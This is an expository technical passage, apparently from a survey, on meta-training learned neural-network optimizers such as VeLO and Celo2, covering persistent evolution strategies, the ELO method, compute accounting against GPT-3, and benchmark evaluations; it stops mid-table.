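Ordinary truncated ES starts each segment from a state produced by the unperturbed optimizer, so it measures how θ affects the loss within the current segment but misses θ's effect on that loss through earlier segments. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) corrects this with persistent evolution strategies (PES), a method that keeps each perturbed run going from one segment to the next and multiplies its loss by the sum of all the noise the run has received so far.

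In a hypothetical run, raising θ by one unit during the first segment lowers the second segment's loss by 3, while raising it by one unit during the second segment increases that loss by 1. The true derivative of that loss is −3 + 1 = −2. Truncated ES perturbs θ only during the second segment, so it estimates the derivative as +1 and moves θ in the wrong direction.

PES adds noise ε₁ in the first segment and ε₂ in the second. The paired runs differ in loss by 2(−3ε₁ + ε₂), and PES multiplies this difference by (ε₁ + ε₂)/(2σ²). The noise draws are independent, so the product ε₁ε₂ averages to zero, while ε₁² and ε₂² each average to σ². The estimate therefore averages to −3 + 1 = −2, the correct gradient. The outer loop can therefore update after every segment without favoring short-term progress.

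Vicol and colleagues used PES to meta-train an optimizer for a small image classifier, with 1,000-step runs split into segments of only four steps. PES reached lower losses than truncated ES, and its results varied less with the optimizer's starting weights. Some error remains because θ changes between segments, so each segment starts from a state that older versions of the optimizer produced. Small outer steps limit this error, known as hysteresis, but slow meta-training.

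PES also adds noise, because the terms in ε₁ε₂ vanish only on average. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (Li, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under a simplifying assumption about the loss, the variance is lowest when a run keeps the same noise from start to finish. In the example above, this reduces the variance of a single pair from 24 to 8. In *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023), Paul Vicol independently proposed a similar method whose variance does not depend on the number of segments.

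Li and colleagues compared the methods by meta-training an optimizer with 1,762 meta-parameters on 1,000-step runs. PES took 5 times as long as noise reuse to reach a loss that noise reuse achieved early on, and full-unroll ES took 9 times as long. Truncated ES never reached it in the time available. Both Huang and colleagues and Moudgil and colleagues still used PES for their 2026 optimizers.

### Final loss or average loss

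Suppose one optimizer reaches losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 at three points in a run, and another reaches 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The first has the better average loss, but the second has the better final loss. Most users care about the trained network, which is a reason to use the final loss as the meta-loss. Metz and colleagues did so for VeLO and found that it produced lower final losses than using the average, which is the usual choice. As a side effect, the loss could plateau or even rise for a while during training.

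Average loss works more naturally with truncation than final loss does, because every segment contributes to the score. Vicol and colleagues point out that a final loss can be rewritten as a sum of changes from step to step, but the VeLO team found it simpler to run every problem to the end.

Moudgil and colleagues used average loss as the meta-loss for Celo2, which still performed well at the end of long runs. Celo2's users supply a learning-rate schedule that decays toward the end of training, so the learned rule does not have to learn to take smaller steps late in training. This may make the choice of meta-loss less important for Celo2 than for VeLO, which controls its own step size.

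With several tasks, the meta-loss also needs a common scale, or a task with losses around 5 would outweigh one with losses around 0.01. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* describes dividing each held-out loss by its value at the start of the unroll. ES allows more choice of meta-loss than backpropagation because it needs only a score for each run. Vicol and colleagues used PES to tune a learning-rate schedule directly for validation accuracy, which has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps.

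### Spending the inner steps later in the run

An unbiased estimator still gives no information about steps that meta-training never reaches. Researchers commonly draw the length of each run log-uniformly, for example between 100 and 2,000 steps, and start every run from random weights. With that range, about 58% of the inner steps fall in the first 500 steps of a run, 16% come after step 1,000, and none come after step 2,000. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed Efficient Long-Horizon Learning (ELO), which moves more of this compute to later stages of training.

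ELO saves the state of each inner run at its lowest loss, just before the loss levels off or diverges. The next run resumes from a saved state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts from scratch. Inner training can therefore reach far beyond 2,000 steps without repeating the early part each time. The latest step reached rose from 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 to 91,221 with 0.9. ELO also saves the accumulated PES noise, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased under the same assumptions as before.

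Late stages of training are difficult for an optimizer that has barely learned anything, and resuming this often made meta-training unstable. Huang and colleagues therefore had the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed "expert" at first. With p rising steadily from 0 to 1 over meta-training, the inner network moves by a mixture of the two updates:

update = (1 − p) · expert update + p · learned update

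The meta-loss shifts in the same proportions from an imitation score to the ordinary task loss. The imitation score gives a weight of 0.7 to differences in direction and 0.3 to differences in length. If the expert's update is (3, 4) and the learned one is (6, 8), the score penalizes only the difference in length. Separating direction from length worked better than penalizing the squared difference between the updates. By the end, the learned optimizer is trained on task loss alone and can depart from the expert.

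Huang and colleagues applied ELO to a 32-unit version of small_fc_lopt, with Adam as the expert, and to Celo2, with Muon as the expert. Celo2 uses a similar small network but then orthogonalizes its updates to weight matrices, as Muon does. They meta-trained on four image-classification datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They shrank the images to 8×8 pixels, and the network being optimized had a single layer of 32 units. Meta-training ran for 100,000 outer updates with 50-step segments.

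They then trained two much larger image classifiers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation for each optimizer. The "staged" version of small_fc_lopt is a baseline that combined gradually longer unrolls with imitation of Adam. The table shows validation accuracy:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
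| small_fc_lopt | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc_lopt, staged | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| small_fc_lopt with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO greatly improved small_fc_lopt on the vision transformer, where it had done very badly, but small_fc_lopt still trailed AdamW on ResNet-50. Celo2 already matched or beat AdamW without ELO, which added only about half a percentage point. Long-horizon meta-training and a more stable update rule seem to solve some of the same problems.

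On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than AdamW, Muon and the original Celo2. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat AdamW and the original Celo2, but Muon did best. All three models trained for 18,000 to 19,000 steps, so the ranking changed with model size, not run length.

Tests on small_fc_lopt separated the effects of ELO's two parts, the expert and resuming from saved states. Resuming without the expert produced large, noisy meta-gradients and poor results on a 30-million-parameter language model. The expert alone improved results substantially, and adding resumed runs improved them further, by a margin that grew later in training. Much of the benefit therefore came from the hand-designed optimizer that the outer loop used as a starting point.

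On one H100 GPU, meta-training small_fc_lopt took 4 hours 23 minutes with ELO and 3 hours 14 minutes without it, for the same number of outer updates. Celo2 took 6 hours 25 minutes with ELO and 5 hours 11 minutes without it. These times exclude the search for ELO's own settings, which covered nine resume probabilities and nine weightings of the imitation score. Huang and colleagues chose the final resume probability using the 124-million-parameter language model, so the result on that model is a weaker test of generalization. A probability of 0.1 had worked best on their smaller ImageNet test.

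Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model scales than strong hand-designed ones. They lacked the compute to try large-scale meta-training, which they consider crucial for broader generalization. They also suggest combining ELO with rules that adjust updates according to a network's width, which could improve transfer to larger models without more meta-training compute.

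## How VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months were spent

Google's VeLO team had the compute for large-scale meta-training that Huang and colleagues lacked. In 2023, Rezk and colleagues called VeLO the largest attempt yet to train a general-purpose optimizer. The team used the 4,000 TPU-months in a single run that lasted about a month. They trained every inner problem to the end, which takes a lot of compute, and limited the total mainly by keeping most of the problems small.

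### Generating the problems

Researchers can gather text and images from the internet, but there is no comparable supply of training problems, so Metz and colleagues wrote a program that generates them at random from nine families. Four families involve training image classifiers, which can be fully connected networks, convolutional networks, residual networks or vision transformers. Two involve training autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images. Two involve training language models, which are either recurrent networks or transformers. The last involves training a small learned optimizer.

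The program then fills in the details. A fully connected network, for example, gets up to four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units, a batch size between 4 and 512, and images from one of five datasets, shrunk to between 4 and 32 pixels wide. Its activation function may be a standard one such as ReLU, or a sine or cosine, which few practitioners use. Metz and colleagues chose these ranges largely by judgment, and they suspected the mixture was far too diverse in some areas and lacking in others.

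Task augmentation adds further variety, most commonly by rescaling the weights. Suppose a network starts with a weight of 0.5 and the program draws a factor of 10. The program stores the weight as 5, and the network divides it by 10 before using it, so the network still computes the same function. But if the gradient for the original weight was 2, the gradient for the stored number is 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves the effective weight by 0.002 instead of 0.2, and Adam moves it by 0.01 instead of 0.1. An optimizer meta-trained on many such factors can't rely on one step size. The factors range from 0.001 to 1,000, and they may apply to the whole network, to each tensor or to each parameter separately. About 71% of problems include some rescaling.

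Other augmentations imitate difficult training conditions. The program lowers the numerical precision of 20% of problems and cuts the batch size of another random 20%. It replaces the exact gradient with a noisy ES estimate in 8% of problems. It also delays each gradient by up to eight steps in 5% of problems, as can happen when many machines train one network without waiting for each other.

### Favoring fast problems

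Some generated problems took 10,000 times as long per step as others, so a few slow ones could have used up most of the compute. Timing every candidate problem was impractical because compiling one for the chip can take minutes, even when running it takes seconds. The team instead timed about 10,000 random problems and trained neural networks to predict, in milliseconds, the time per step from a problem's description.

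For each new problem, the program draws a time limit and accepts only candidates predicted to meet it. The limits are 20, 100 and 400 microseconds and 1 millisecond per step. The paper gives their probabilities as 0.65, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, which add up to 1.1, so at least one is wrong. Whichever it is, the 20-microsecond limit applies to roughly 60% of draws, and under that limit the program considers only five of the image families. Language models, residual networks and learned optimizers can appear only in the remaining 40%. If the program chooses evenly among all nine families in those draws, language models make up about 9% of all problems. Someone hoping to use VeLO on language models would want a much larger share, though the later stages of the run shifted toward bigger problems.

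### A month on idle chips

One central machine held VeLO's weights. Each worker, a single TPU chip, fetched the current weights, used slightly perturbed versions of them to train some networks, and sent back an ES estimate of the outer gradient. The central machine averaged these estimates and updated VeLO using Adam.

Workers exchanged little data relative to their computation, so they did not need a supercomputer's fast connections. Most were chips that Google had designed to run finished models and that were sitting idle in data centers around the world. The number in use varied from about 1,000 to just over 4,000. The chips came from three generations of hardware, and Google could take them back at any time. Around 100 more were used only to test VeLO as it trained.

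Small problems make poor use of such chips, so each worker trained several networks side by side. Networks with the same layers and dataset but different starting weights or activation functions can share one compiled program. Compiling a set of programs took about 40 minutes, so a worker kept eight and cycled through them. The central machine discarded any gradient computed with optimizer weights more than about ten updates old. Updates came every six minutes on average, so a worker had roughly an hour to return its result, which gave fast problems another advantage.

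Metz and colleagues rescaled every problem's gradient to the same length before averaging, to put the problems on a common scale. This can point the update the wrong way. Suppose a one-dimensional gradient is +1 nine times out of ten and −19 the tenth time. Its true average is −1, but after rescaling, the values are +1 and −1 and the average is +0.8. The team acknowledged that such reversals were possible and that the run no longer minimized any well-defined score. They kept the method because rescaling the losses by hand gave worse results.

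### The four phases

The run did not follow a fixed plan. The team watched VeLO's results on a set of test problems and changed the settings when something went wrong:

| Phase | What had gone wrong | What the team changed | Problems per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Started with the smallest problems, in runs of 200 to 20,000 steps | 131,072 |
| 2 | Overfitting to small problems | Moved to medium-sized problems | 40,960 |
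| 3 | Divergence on some test problems | Returned to an earlier version of VeLO and doubled the batch | 81,920 |
| 4 | Poor results in long runs | Raised the maximum run length to 200,000 steps and added larger problems | |

Phase 1 took about 17 days. The team started with short runs on small problems because each update takes less compute that way. In a small experiment with a target of 2,000 steps, the team found that gradually lengthening the runs made meta-training more efficient than using 2,000 steps throughout.

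The divergence in phase 2 appeared on the problems where VeLO was already weakest. In phase 3, the team doubled the number of problems per update because this makes the average gradient less noisy. The change in phase 4 added the most compute. Run lengths were sampled log-uniformly, so raising the maximum from 20,000 to 200,000 steps raised the average from about 4,300 to 28,900. Metz and colleagues reported that this slowed meta-training considerably but dramatically improved long runs. The new maximum also limits VeLO's use, since they describe its performance on longer runs as unreliable.

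When deciding on changes to the run, the team often looked at the 10th percentile of results across the test problems instead of the average. They wanted VeLO to work acceptably on every problem more than they wanted it to be extremely fast on a few, and they found that a better 10th percentile often went along with better results on larger models. Some of the problems they monitored came from the evaluation set they later used to report VeLO's performance. VeLO never trained directly on those problems, but its results on them influenced the team's decisions during the run.

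Metz and colleagues had enough compute for only one full-scale run, and they call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated." No one can tell from a single run how much of the outcome was luck, including VeLO's random starting weights. The state of the cluster also affected training, because the mix of available chips determined which gradients arrived in time. Since the team changed several settings at once in phases 2 and 4, the run does not show which changes were necessary.

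### The totals

According to the plots that Metz and colleagues published, the run comprised about 10,000 outer updates, 17 billion inner problems and 140 trillion inner steps. That is about 8,200 steps per problem, which is plausible because runs averaged 4,300 steps before the change in phase 4 and 28,900 after it. Dividing the hardware time by the number of inner steps gives 75 microseconds of chip time per step. VeLO's fixed overhead alone is 437 microseconds per step when it trains one network, so the chips must have trained many networks in parallel.

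However, the number of problems does not match the batch sizes. Seventeen billion problems in 10,000 updates would be 1.7 million per update, 13 to 41 times the batch sizes in the table. ES trains two networks for each gradient estimate, which could explain a factor of two, but the rest is unexplained. The step count is also labeled an estimate. Both counts could therefore be too high by a factor of ten or more, so hardware time is a safer basis for comparing VeLO with other training runs.

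### Was it ten times GPT-3?

Moudgil and colleagues equate VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months with about ten times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Checking this requires converting chip time into arithmetic. A month is about 2.63 million seconds, so the run used:

4,000 × 2.63 million = 1.05 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

Multiplying the TPU-months by a chip's peak speed gives the most arithmetic the chips could have done. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) lists peak speeds of 275 trillion FLOP per second for the TPU v4 and 123 trillion for the older v3. Most of VeLO's chips were designed for inference (running finished models), and the inference chip of that generation was the TPU v4i. *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) reports that a TPU v4 contains two v4i cores, so a v4i with one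 core would have about half the v4's peak speed.

For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives a total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. How many of VeLO's chips came from each generation is unclear, so each row below assumes that a single type did all the work:

| Chip | Total at peak speed | Relative to GPT-3 | Total at 10% of peak | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.9 |
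| TPU v4i | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| TPU v3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.4 |

The claim that VeLO used ten times as much compute as GPT-3 roughly fits the top row, where every chip is a TPU v4 running at peak speed. That much compute would put VeLO above PaLM, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the figures for GPT-3 and PaLM count the arithmetic needed for training, not what their hardware could have done at peak speed.

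Metz and colleagues report that the matrix units in the TPUs used to meta-train VeLO ran at less than 10% of capacity. These units provide nearly all of a TPU's arithmetic. The chips spent much of their time moving data between memory and processor. At 10% of peak, the run did at most about as much arithmetic as GPT-3's training, and perhaps half as much if most of the chips were v4i or v3. Each TPU v4 also has vector units for simpler operations, but their published size and clock speed imply that they could add only about 2% of the chip's peak.

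The true total may be much lower still. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on 16×16 color images in batches of 64, has about 116,000 weights. At six FLOP per weight per example, a training step takes about 45 million FLOP, and VeLO's update roughly doubles that. If the average inner step were this size, 140 trillion steps would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 4% of GPT-3's total. This is only a rough illustration, because most of the problems were probably smaller than this one but the average depends heavily on the rarer, larger ones.

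Jouppi and colleagues measured average power of 170 watts for a TPU v4 and 220 watts for a v3 in production use. At those rates, 4,000 TPU-months would use 500 to 640 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling or the host computers. For comparison, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts GPT-3's training at 1,287 megawatt-hours.

A fourth comparison is with what the same chips could have done instead. Jouppi and colleagues report that a large language model can train at about 60% of peak speed on a TPU v4 supercomputer. At that rate, 4,000 TPU-months would be enough to train GPT-3 five or six times. But VeLO's chips were scattered around the world and connected by ordinary networks, so Google could not have used most of them that way. "Ten times GPT-3" is a reasonable upper bound on the capacity VeLO occupied, but it greatly overstates the computation VeLO performed.

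### The factor of 100 million

Metz and colleagues conclude that learned update rules can beat hand-designed ones, but that this takes far more compute than most supervised learning tasks (training on labeled examples), "by a factor of around 100 million." The factor depends on the task. Dividing VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months by 100 million leaves 105 seconds on one TPU, enough to train a small image classifier. For a task that takes an hour, the factor is about 3 million. For GPT-3, it is between 5 and 6, even on the generous assumption that VeLO's chips were all TPU v4s.

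The VeLO team could meta-train on a narrow set of small problems in a couple of hours on four TPUs. The full run took about 365,000 times as much chip time because it covered many kinds of problems, larger networks and longer runs. The factor of 100 million is therefore better understood as a measure of the compute this team used to achieve generality, with a method they themselves considered inefficient, than as a fixed requirement for learning an update rule.

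Metz and colleagues expected the compute needed to meta-train learned optimizers to fall, as it had for neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks. Architecture search originally needed hundreds of accelerators, and later methods were multiple orders of magnitude more efficient. The researchers thought better curricula and truncated methods such as PES could bring a similar improvement to learned optimizers. They had chosen full unrolls partly to reduce communication between machines.

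### The run before VeLO

Four of VeLO's eleven authors had helped meta-train an earlier general-purpose optimizer in 2020, described in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*. That run used about 60,000 CPU cores for a month. The researchers found that GPUs were no faster without special optimization, because the work consisted of training many tiny networks one after another. They suggested training several networks at once on each machine, which the VeLO team later did.

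The 2020 optimizer trained on about 6,000 tasks, each taking less than 100 milliseconds per step. Unlike VeLO, it began with truncated unrolls of 240 to 360 steps. To correct the resulting bias, the researchers tried lengthening the unrolls to 10,000 steps and, separately, switching to PES. Both gave similar final performance, but PES took half the time. The meta-loss was the loss on held-out data, and the optimizer also took a separate validation loss as input, which helped it detect overfitting.

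Metz and colleagues put VeLO at two orders of magnitude more compute and three orders of magnitude more tasks than this earlier run. Other measures give a very different picture:

| | 2020 optimizer | VeLO |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware time | 5,000 CPU-core-years | 333 TPU-years |
| Energy | about 200 MWh | 500–640 MWh, chips only |
| Longest inner run | 10,000 steps | 200,000 steps |

VeLO used one-fifteenth as many device-years and about three times as much energy. The hundredfold increase makes sense only as a comparison of the hardware's capacity for arithmetic. If VeLO's chips were mostly v4i, that increase implies about 90 billion FLOP per second for each CPU core, which is close to a server core's peak speed. TPUs running below 10% of their peak would have delivered a smaller increase in useful training.

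On average, the 2020 optimizer did better than Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, but worse than Adam with the best of 1,000 combinations of eight settings for each task. The researchers also used it to train new copies of itself from scratch, a problem unlike any in its task distribution. It matched Adam for about 10,000 outer updates, the length of its longest meta-training runs, and then got worse.

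The main reason to try a larger run came from an experiment that varied the number of training tasks. The researchers meta-trained optimizers on random subsets of the 6,000 tasks and tested them all on the same held-out tasks. Optimizers trained on small subsets did poorly and their results varied widely between random starts, while training on more tasks made the losses lower and more consistent. The held-out tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment supported collecting more tasks of the same kind but did not test whether the benefit would extend to much larger models.

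## How far VeLO generalized

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on tasks ranging from small ones like those in its meta-training to less similar ones, including a simulated robot and a language model with 8 billion parameters. They ran VeLO once per task, without tuning, and mostly reported training loss, which meta-training had optimized. VeLO did very well on small tasks but fell behind ordinary optimizers on much larger models and longer runs. In 2023, Rezk and colleagues tested it on part of a public benchmark and disputed some of the favorable results.

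### Eighty-three small tasks

The test closest to meta-training was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks that each take under an hour to train on one chip. The tasks use common models, such as small convolutional networks, autoencoders and language models, with more conventional settings than the randomly generated problems used in meta-training. Because the tasks are small, Metz and colleagues could tune the baseline optimizers heavily. They tried 15 hand-designed optimizers at a range of learning rates and ran 1,000 tuning trials of NAdamW on every task.

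VeLO beat all 15 learning-rate-tuned optimizers on all 83 tasks. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to match it on about half of the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat the best of the 1,000 NAdamW trials on over 85% of tasks. Its best result came on a network with dropout, which randomly disables units during training. Every optimizer except VeLO and NAdamW failed on that task. On its worst task, a recurrent language model with a large vocabulary, VeLO came second.

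To measure VeLO's speedup over Adam, Metz and colleagues ran VeLO for 10,000 steps and counted how many steps Adam took to reach the same loss. If Adam took 40,000 steps, the speedup was 4. They ran Adam for at most 300,000 steps, so they could not measure a speedup above 30.

VeLO's speedup is smaller in time than in steps, because each VeLO step takes longer. On the 87-million-parameter vision transformer that Janson and colleagues timed, a VeLO run that needed a quarter of AdamW's steps would be about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW with their kernels, but would take 2.6 times as long as AdamW without them.

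The comparison also favored VeLO because Adam's learning rate stayed constant during each run. VeLO learned to shrink its steps toward the end of training, and in tests with different run lengths the loss fell rapidly just before the end. A hand-designed schedule can have the same effect. In the noisy two-parameter problem that illustrated short-horizon bias, gradient descent reached a loss of 0.085 in 300 steps with a learning rate of 1 that dropped to 0.1 for the last ten steps. The best constant rate, about 0.22, takes about 690 steps to reach the same loss. By VeLOdrome's measure, the schedule alone gives a speedup of 2.3.

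The fourfold speedup is relative to Adam with a constant learning rate, though Metz and colleagues used a stronger set of baselines for some other comparisons, including Adam with two kinds of learning-rate decay. The NAdamW result is better evidence for VeLO because the 1,000 trials covered cosine decay, a common schedule that smoothly lowers the learning rate, as well as weight decay and Adam's other constants. VeLO's advantage on most of these tasks therefore can't come from scheduling alone. But VeLOdrome wasn't a fully independent test, because results on some of its tasks had guided the team's decisions during meta-training.

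### Six larger workloads

Metz and colleagues next used six workloads from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. These models are much larger than nearly all of those in meta-training. Adam got 20 trials on each, with a warmup, a cosine decay, and randomly drawn values for the learning rate and weight decay. VeLO again got one run of the same length:

| Workload | VeLO's training loss against Adam's best trial |
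|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Lower |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | About equal |
| Transformer, German–English translation | Lower |
| DeepSpeech, speech recognition | Lower |
| Conformer, speech recognition | About equal |
| Graph network, molecular properties (OGBG) | Higher |

Meta-training included no speech data or translation tasks, so these results show transfer to new data and tasks. Results on held-out data were less consistent. VeLO did better than Adam on the vision transformer but worse on ResNet-50, where it had matched Adam's training loss.

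### Unfamiliar kinds of model

VeLO also worked on several kinds of model that meta-training had not included. It roughly matched the 1,000-trial NAdamW search on neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a 3D scene from photographs, and did as well as that search or better on MLP-Mixers, a type of image classifier. On a 200-million-parameter transformer that learned to play 46 Atari games from recorded play, it performed about as well as tuned Adam.

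The baselines varied in strength. In object detection, VeLO beat the model's usual optimizer, plain gradient descent with a stepwise learning-rate schedule. When the researchers trained a small image classifier to imitate a larger one, VeLO beat the published baseline at every run length. The strongest baseline was an Adam setup that researchers had spent more than a year tuning by hand for large vision transformers. VeLO matched or beat that setup on the smaller versions (ViT-B) but did worse on the larger ones.

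VeLO had a different problem on a language model with 100 million parameters. Many runs diverged because the network's internal activations grew until they exceeded the available numerical precision. Metz and colleagues fixed this by adding a small amount of weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. This gave users a setting to tune, although VeLO was designed to have none. With weight decay, VeLO did better at small batch sizes than Adafactor with a tuned learning rate, but worse at very large ones.

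On small transformers, with the total number of examples held fixed, VeLO could use batches about ten times as large as Adam could before the final loss got worse. Disappointingly, this advantage did not appear at 100 million parameters.

### Larger models, longer runs and other failures

Metz and colleagues report that VeLO's performance relative to other optimizers declines above about 500 million parameters. Their cleanest evidence comes from vision transformers, because the researchers trained all sizes on the same dataset for the same number of images. VeLO began to lag at about 300 million parameters and did notably worse than Adam at 650 million. Moudgil and colleagues similarly put the limit of its generalization at 600 million. Few of the meta-training problems were even 5% as large as a 500-million-parameter model.

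The most extreme test was a single training run of an 8-billion-parameter language model on 160 billion tokens of text. VeLO was unstable even with weight decay. After the same number of steps, VeLO had a higher loss than an untuned Adafactor, although it had processed four times as much text because its batches were larger.

VeLO did poorly on long runs even when the model was small. On a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals, it did better in 46,000 steps than Adam did in 184,000. It kept its advantage in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps (the meta-training maximum) or more, it did worse than Adam and worse than in its own shorter runs.

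VeLO also has trouble continuing a run past its planned end, because its behavior depends on the fraction of training completed and every meta-training run had started from random weights. Metz and colleagues compared ways of continuing on 620 tasks, each with 20,000 steps in total. Simply letting VeLO run past its planned end gave the worst result on 52% of tasks. The best method kept VeLO's internal state and raised the planned number of steps to cover both parts of the run. A single uninterrupted run beat this method on only 54% of tasks, so the method recovers most of the loss.

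VeLO has more difficulty starting from a network that another optimizer has trained. In the team's test, the loss spiked immediately, as it did when they reset VeLO's state between two of its own runs. This limits VeLO's use for fine-tuning, which usually starts from a model that someone else trained.

The last failure was in reinforcement learning, on a standard task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run by earning rewards. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot trained by VeLO learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than one trained by Adam at its default settings. With gradients estimated by ES, it learned only to stand still. Changing the planned number of steps, from 100 up to 10,000, solved neither problem. Model size is not the cause, because the robot's control network had only 32 units per layer. Meta-training had also included noisy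 ES gradients, so the most likely cause is the reinforcement learning problem itself.

### How to time an optimizer fairly

Speed comparisons depend heavily on their setup. One optimizer may lead early in a run and another late, so a speedup measured at one loss can disappear at another. Tuning can also change which optimizer is fastest. In response, an MLCommons working group designed AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long each training algorithm takes to reach a fixed target. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the group urged researchers to submit new algorithms, partly to end what it saw as a cycle of hype and abandonment.

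AlgoPerf fixes the model, dataset, hardware, target and time limit for each workload, so entrants can change only the training algorithm. One set of rules gives each algorithm several tuning trials in parallel and counts the fastest. The other, called self-tuning, allows a single run with no outside tuning, and any time the algorithm spends trying out settings counts toward its total. A learned optimizer that needs no tuning belongs under the self-tuning rules.

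The score compares each algorithm with the fastest on the same workload. If r is an algorithm's time divided by the fastest time and c is a cutoff, then:

score = average over workloads of (c − r) / (c − 1)

A workload counts as zero if the algorithm misses the target or if r exceeds the cutoff c. Suppose there are four workloads and c is 4. If an algorithm is fastest on one workload, takes 1.6 times the fastest time on another and misses the target on the other two, its score is (1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.45. The score depends on which other algorithms take part, so scores from different competitions are not comparable.

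### An independent test on four workloads

Rezk and colleagues applied this method to VeLO on four of the benchmark's workloads: ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the OGBG graph network, a network that reconstructs MRI scans (fastMRI), and a model that predicts clicks on advertisements (Criteo). They tried to choose workloads close to VeLO's meta-training. They compared VeLO with Adam, NAdam, NAdamW and two versions of gradient descent with momentum. Each of these five used one setting for all workloads, picked without a search. The three Adam variants used a warmup and a cosine decay.

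They set separate targets for training and validation performance, and measured both time and steps. "VeLO short" was told to expect only 75% of the steps that would fit in the time limit:

| Optimizer | Training, time | Validation, time | Training, steps | Validation, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
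| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| VeLO short | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

The momentum methods missed every target and so scored zero. Each of the four workloads contributes at most 0.25 to a method's score. On training time, Adam was fastest on all four. VeLO reached only the OGBG target, in 13,215 seconds compared with Adam's 9,277. On validation time, VeLO reached three targets and Adam reached one.

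Slow steps explain little of VeLO's poor training scores. On Criteo, its steps took about 39% longer than NAdamW's, and on ImageNet they took about 18% longer than steps of gradient descent with momentum. On the other two workloads, its steps took about as long as momentum's. VeLO also trailed Adam on training when Rezk and colleagues counted steps instead of seconds.

The step scores understate how well VeLO did, however. VeLO reached two of the four training targets, in about 1.5 times as many steps as Adam, and still scored 0.00. On validation, it was the only optimizer to reach all four targets, yet it scored below Adam, which reached two. Most of the published step scores match a cutoff of about 1.5, a harsh one for an optimizer that is reliable but rarely the fastest. Recalculating from the step counts with a cutoff of 4 gives these scores:

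| | Training, steps | Validation, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| VeLO | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Adam still wins clearly on training, but VeLO now wins clearly on validation.

A tiny change in a target can also change the scores. On fastMRI, the validation target was a similarity score of 72.671% when Rezk and colleagues measured time, and 72.659% when they measured steps. Adam missed the first target but was the fastest to reach the second, which accounts for the rise in its score from 0.24 to 0.50. Larger benchmarks have this problem too. When Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues made all nine of AlgoPerf's current targets 10% easier in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), one entry rose from 12th place to 2nd.

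### Whether the step count is a hyperparameter

Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO is not free of hyperparameters (settings the user must choose), because its results depend on the number of training steps specified in advance. VeLO reached the training target in time on Criteo only with the shorter setting, and on OGBG only with the longer one. With the shorter setting, it reached the validation target 6% sooner on ImageNet and 18% sooner on OGBG than with the longer one, but 3% later on fastMRI.

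VeLO's performance does depend on the planned number of steps it is given, but a cosine schedule also needs a planned length. Rezk and colleagues set the schedules of the Adam variants to 75% of the benchmark's suggested number of steps and did not vary this, so their experiment does not show whether VeLO is more sensitive to its planned length than Adam with a schedule would be. Someone who has already decided how long to train can give VeLO that number. The number is harder to choose when the goal is to reach a target as soon as possible, because the user doesn't know in advance how many steps that will take.

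### Why the two evaluations disagree

Rezk and colleagues offered two explanations for the discrepancy. The first is that Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with only one other optimizer, Adam, on the MLCommons workloads. This can't explain the training results, because the optimizer that beat VeLO was Adam. The second is that VeLOdrome resembles VeLO's meta-training more than the MLCommons workloads do. This is probably part of the answer. However, Rezk and colleagues had chosen their workloads to be close to the meta-training problems, and Metz and colleagues had reported good results on most of their own MLCommons workloads.

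A more likely cause is how each group set up Adam. Both tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the original comparison, every Adam trial used weight decay, which tends to raise training loss but helps on new data. Rezk and colleagues describe search spaces of this kind as aimed at validation performance. Their own Adam had no weight decay, so it could fit the training data more closely. They also included a baseline with tuned hyperparameters, which makes the tradeoff visible. The figures come from runs with equal time limits:

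| Optimizer on ImageNet | Training loss | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
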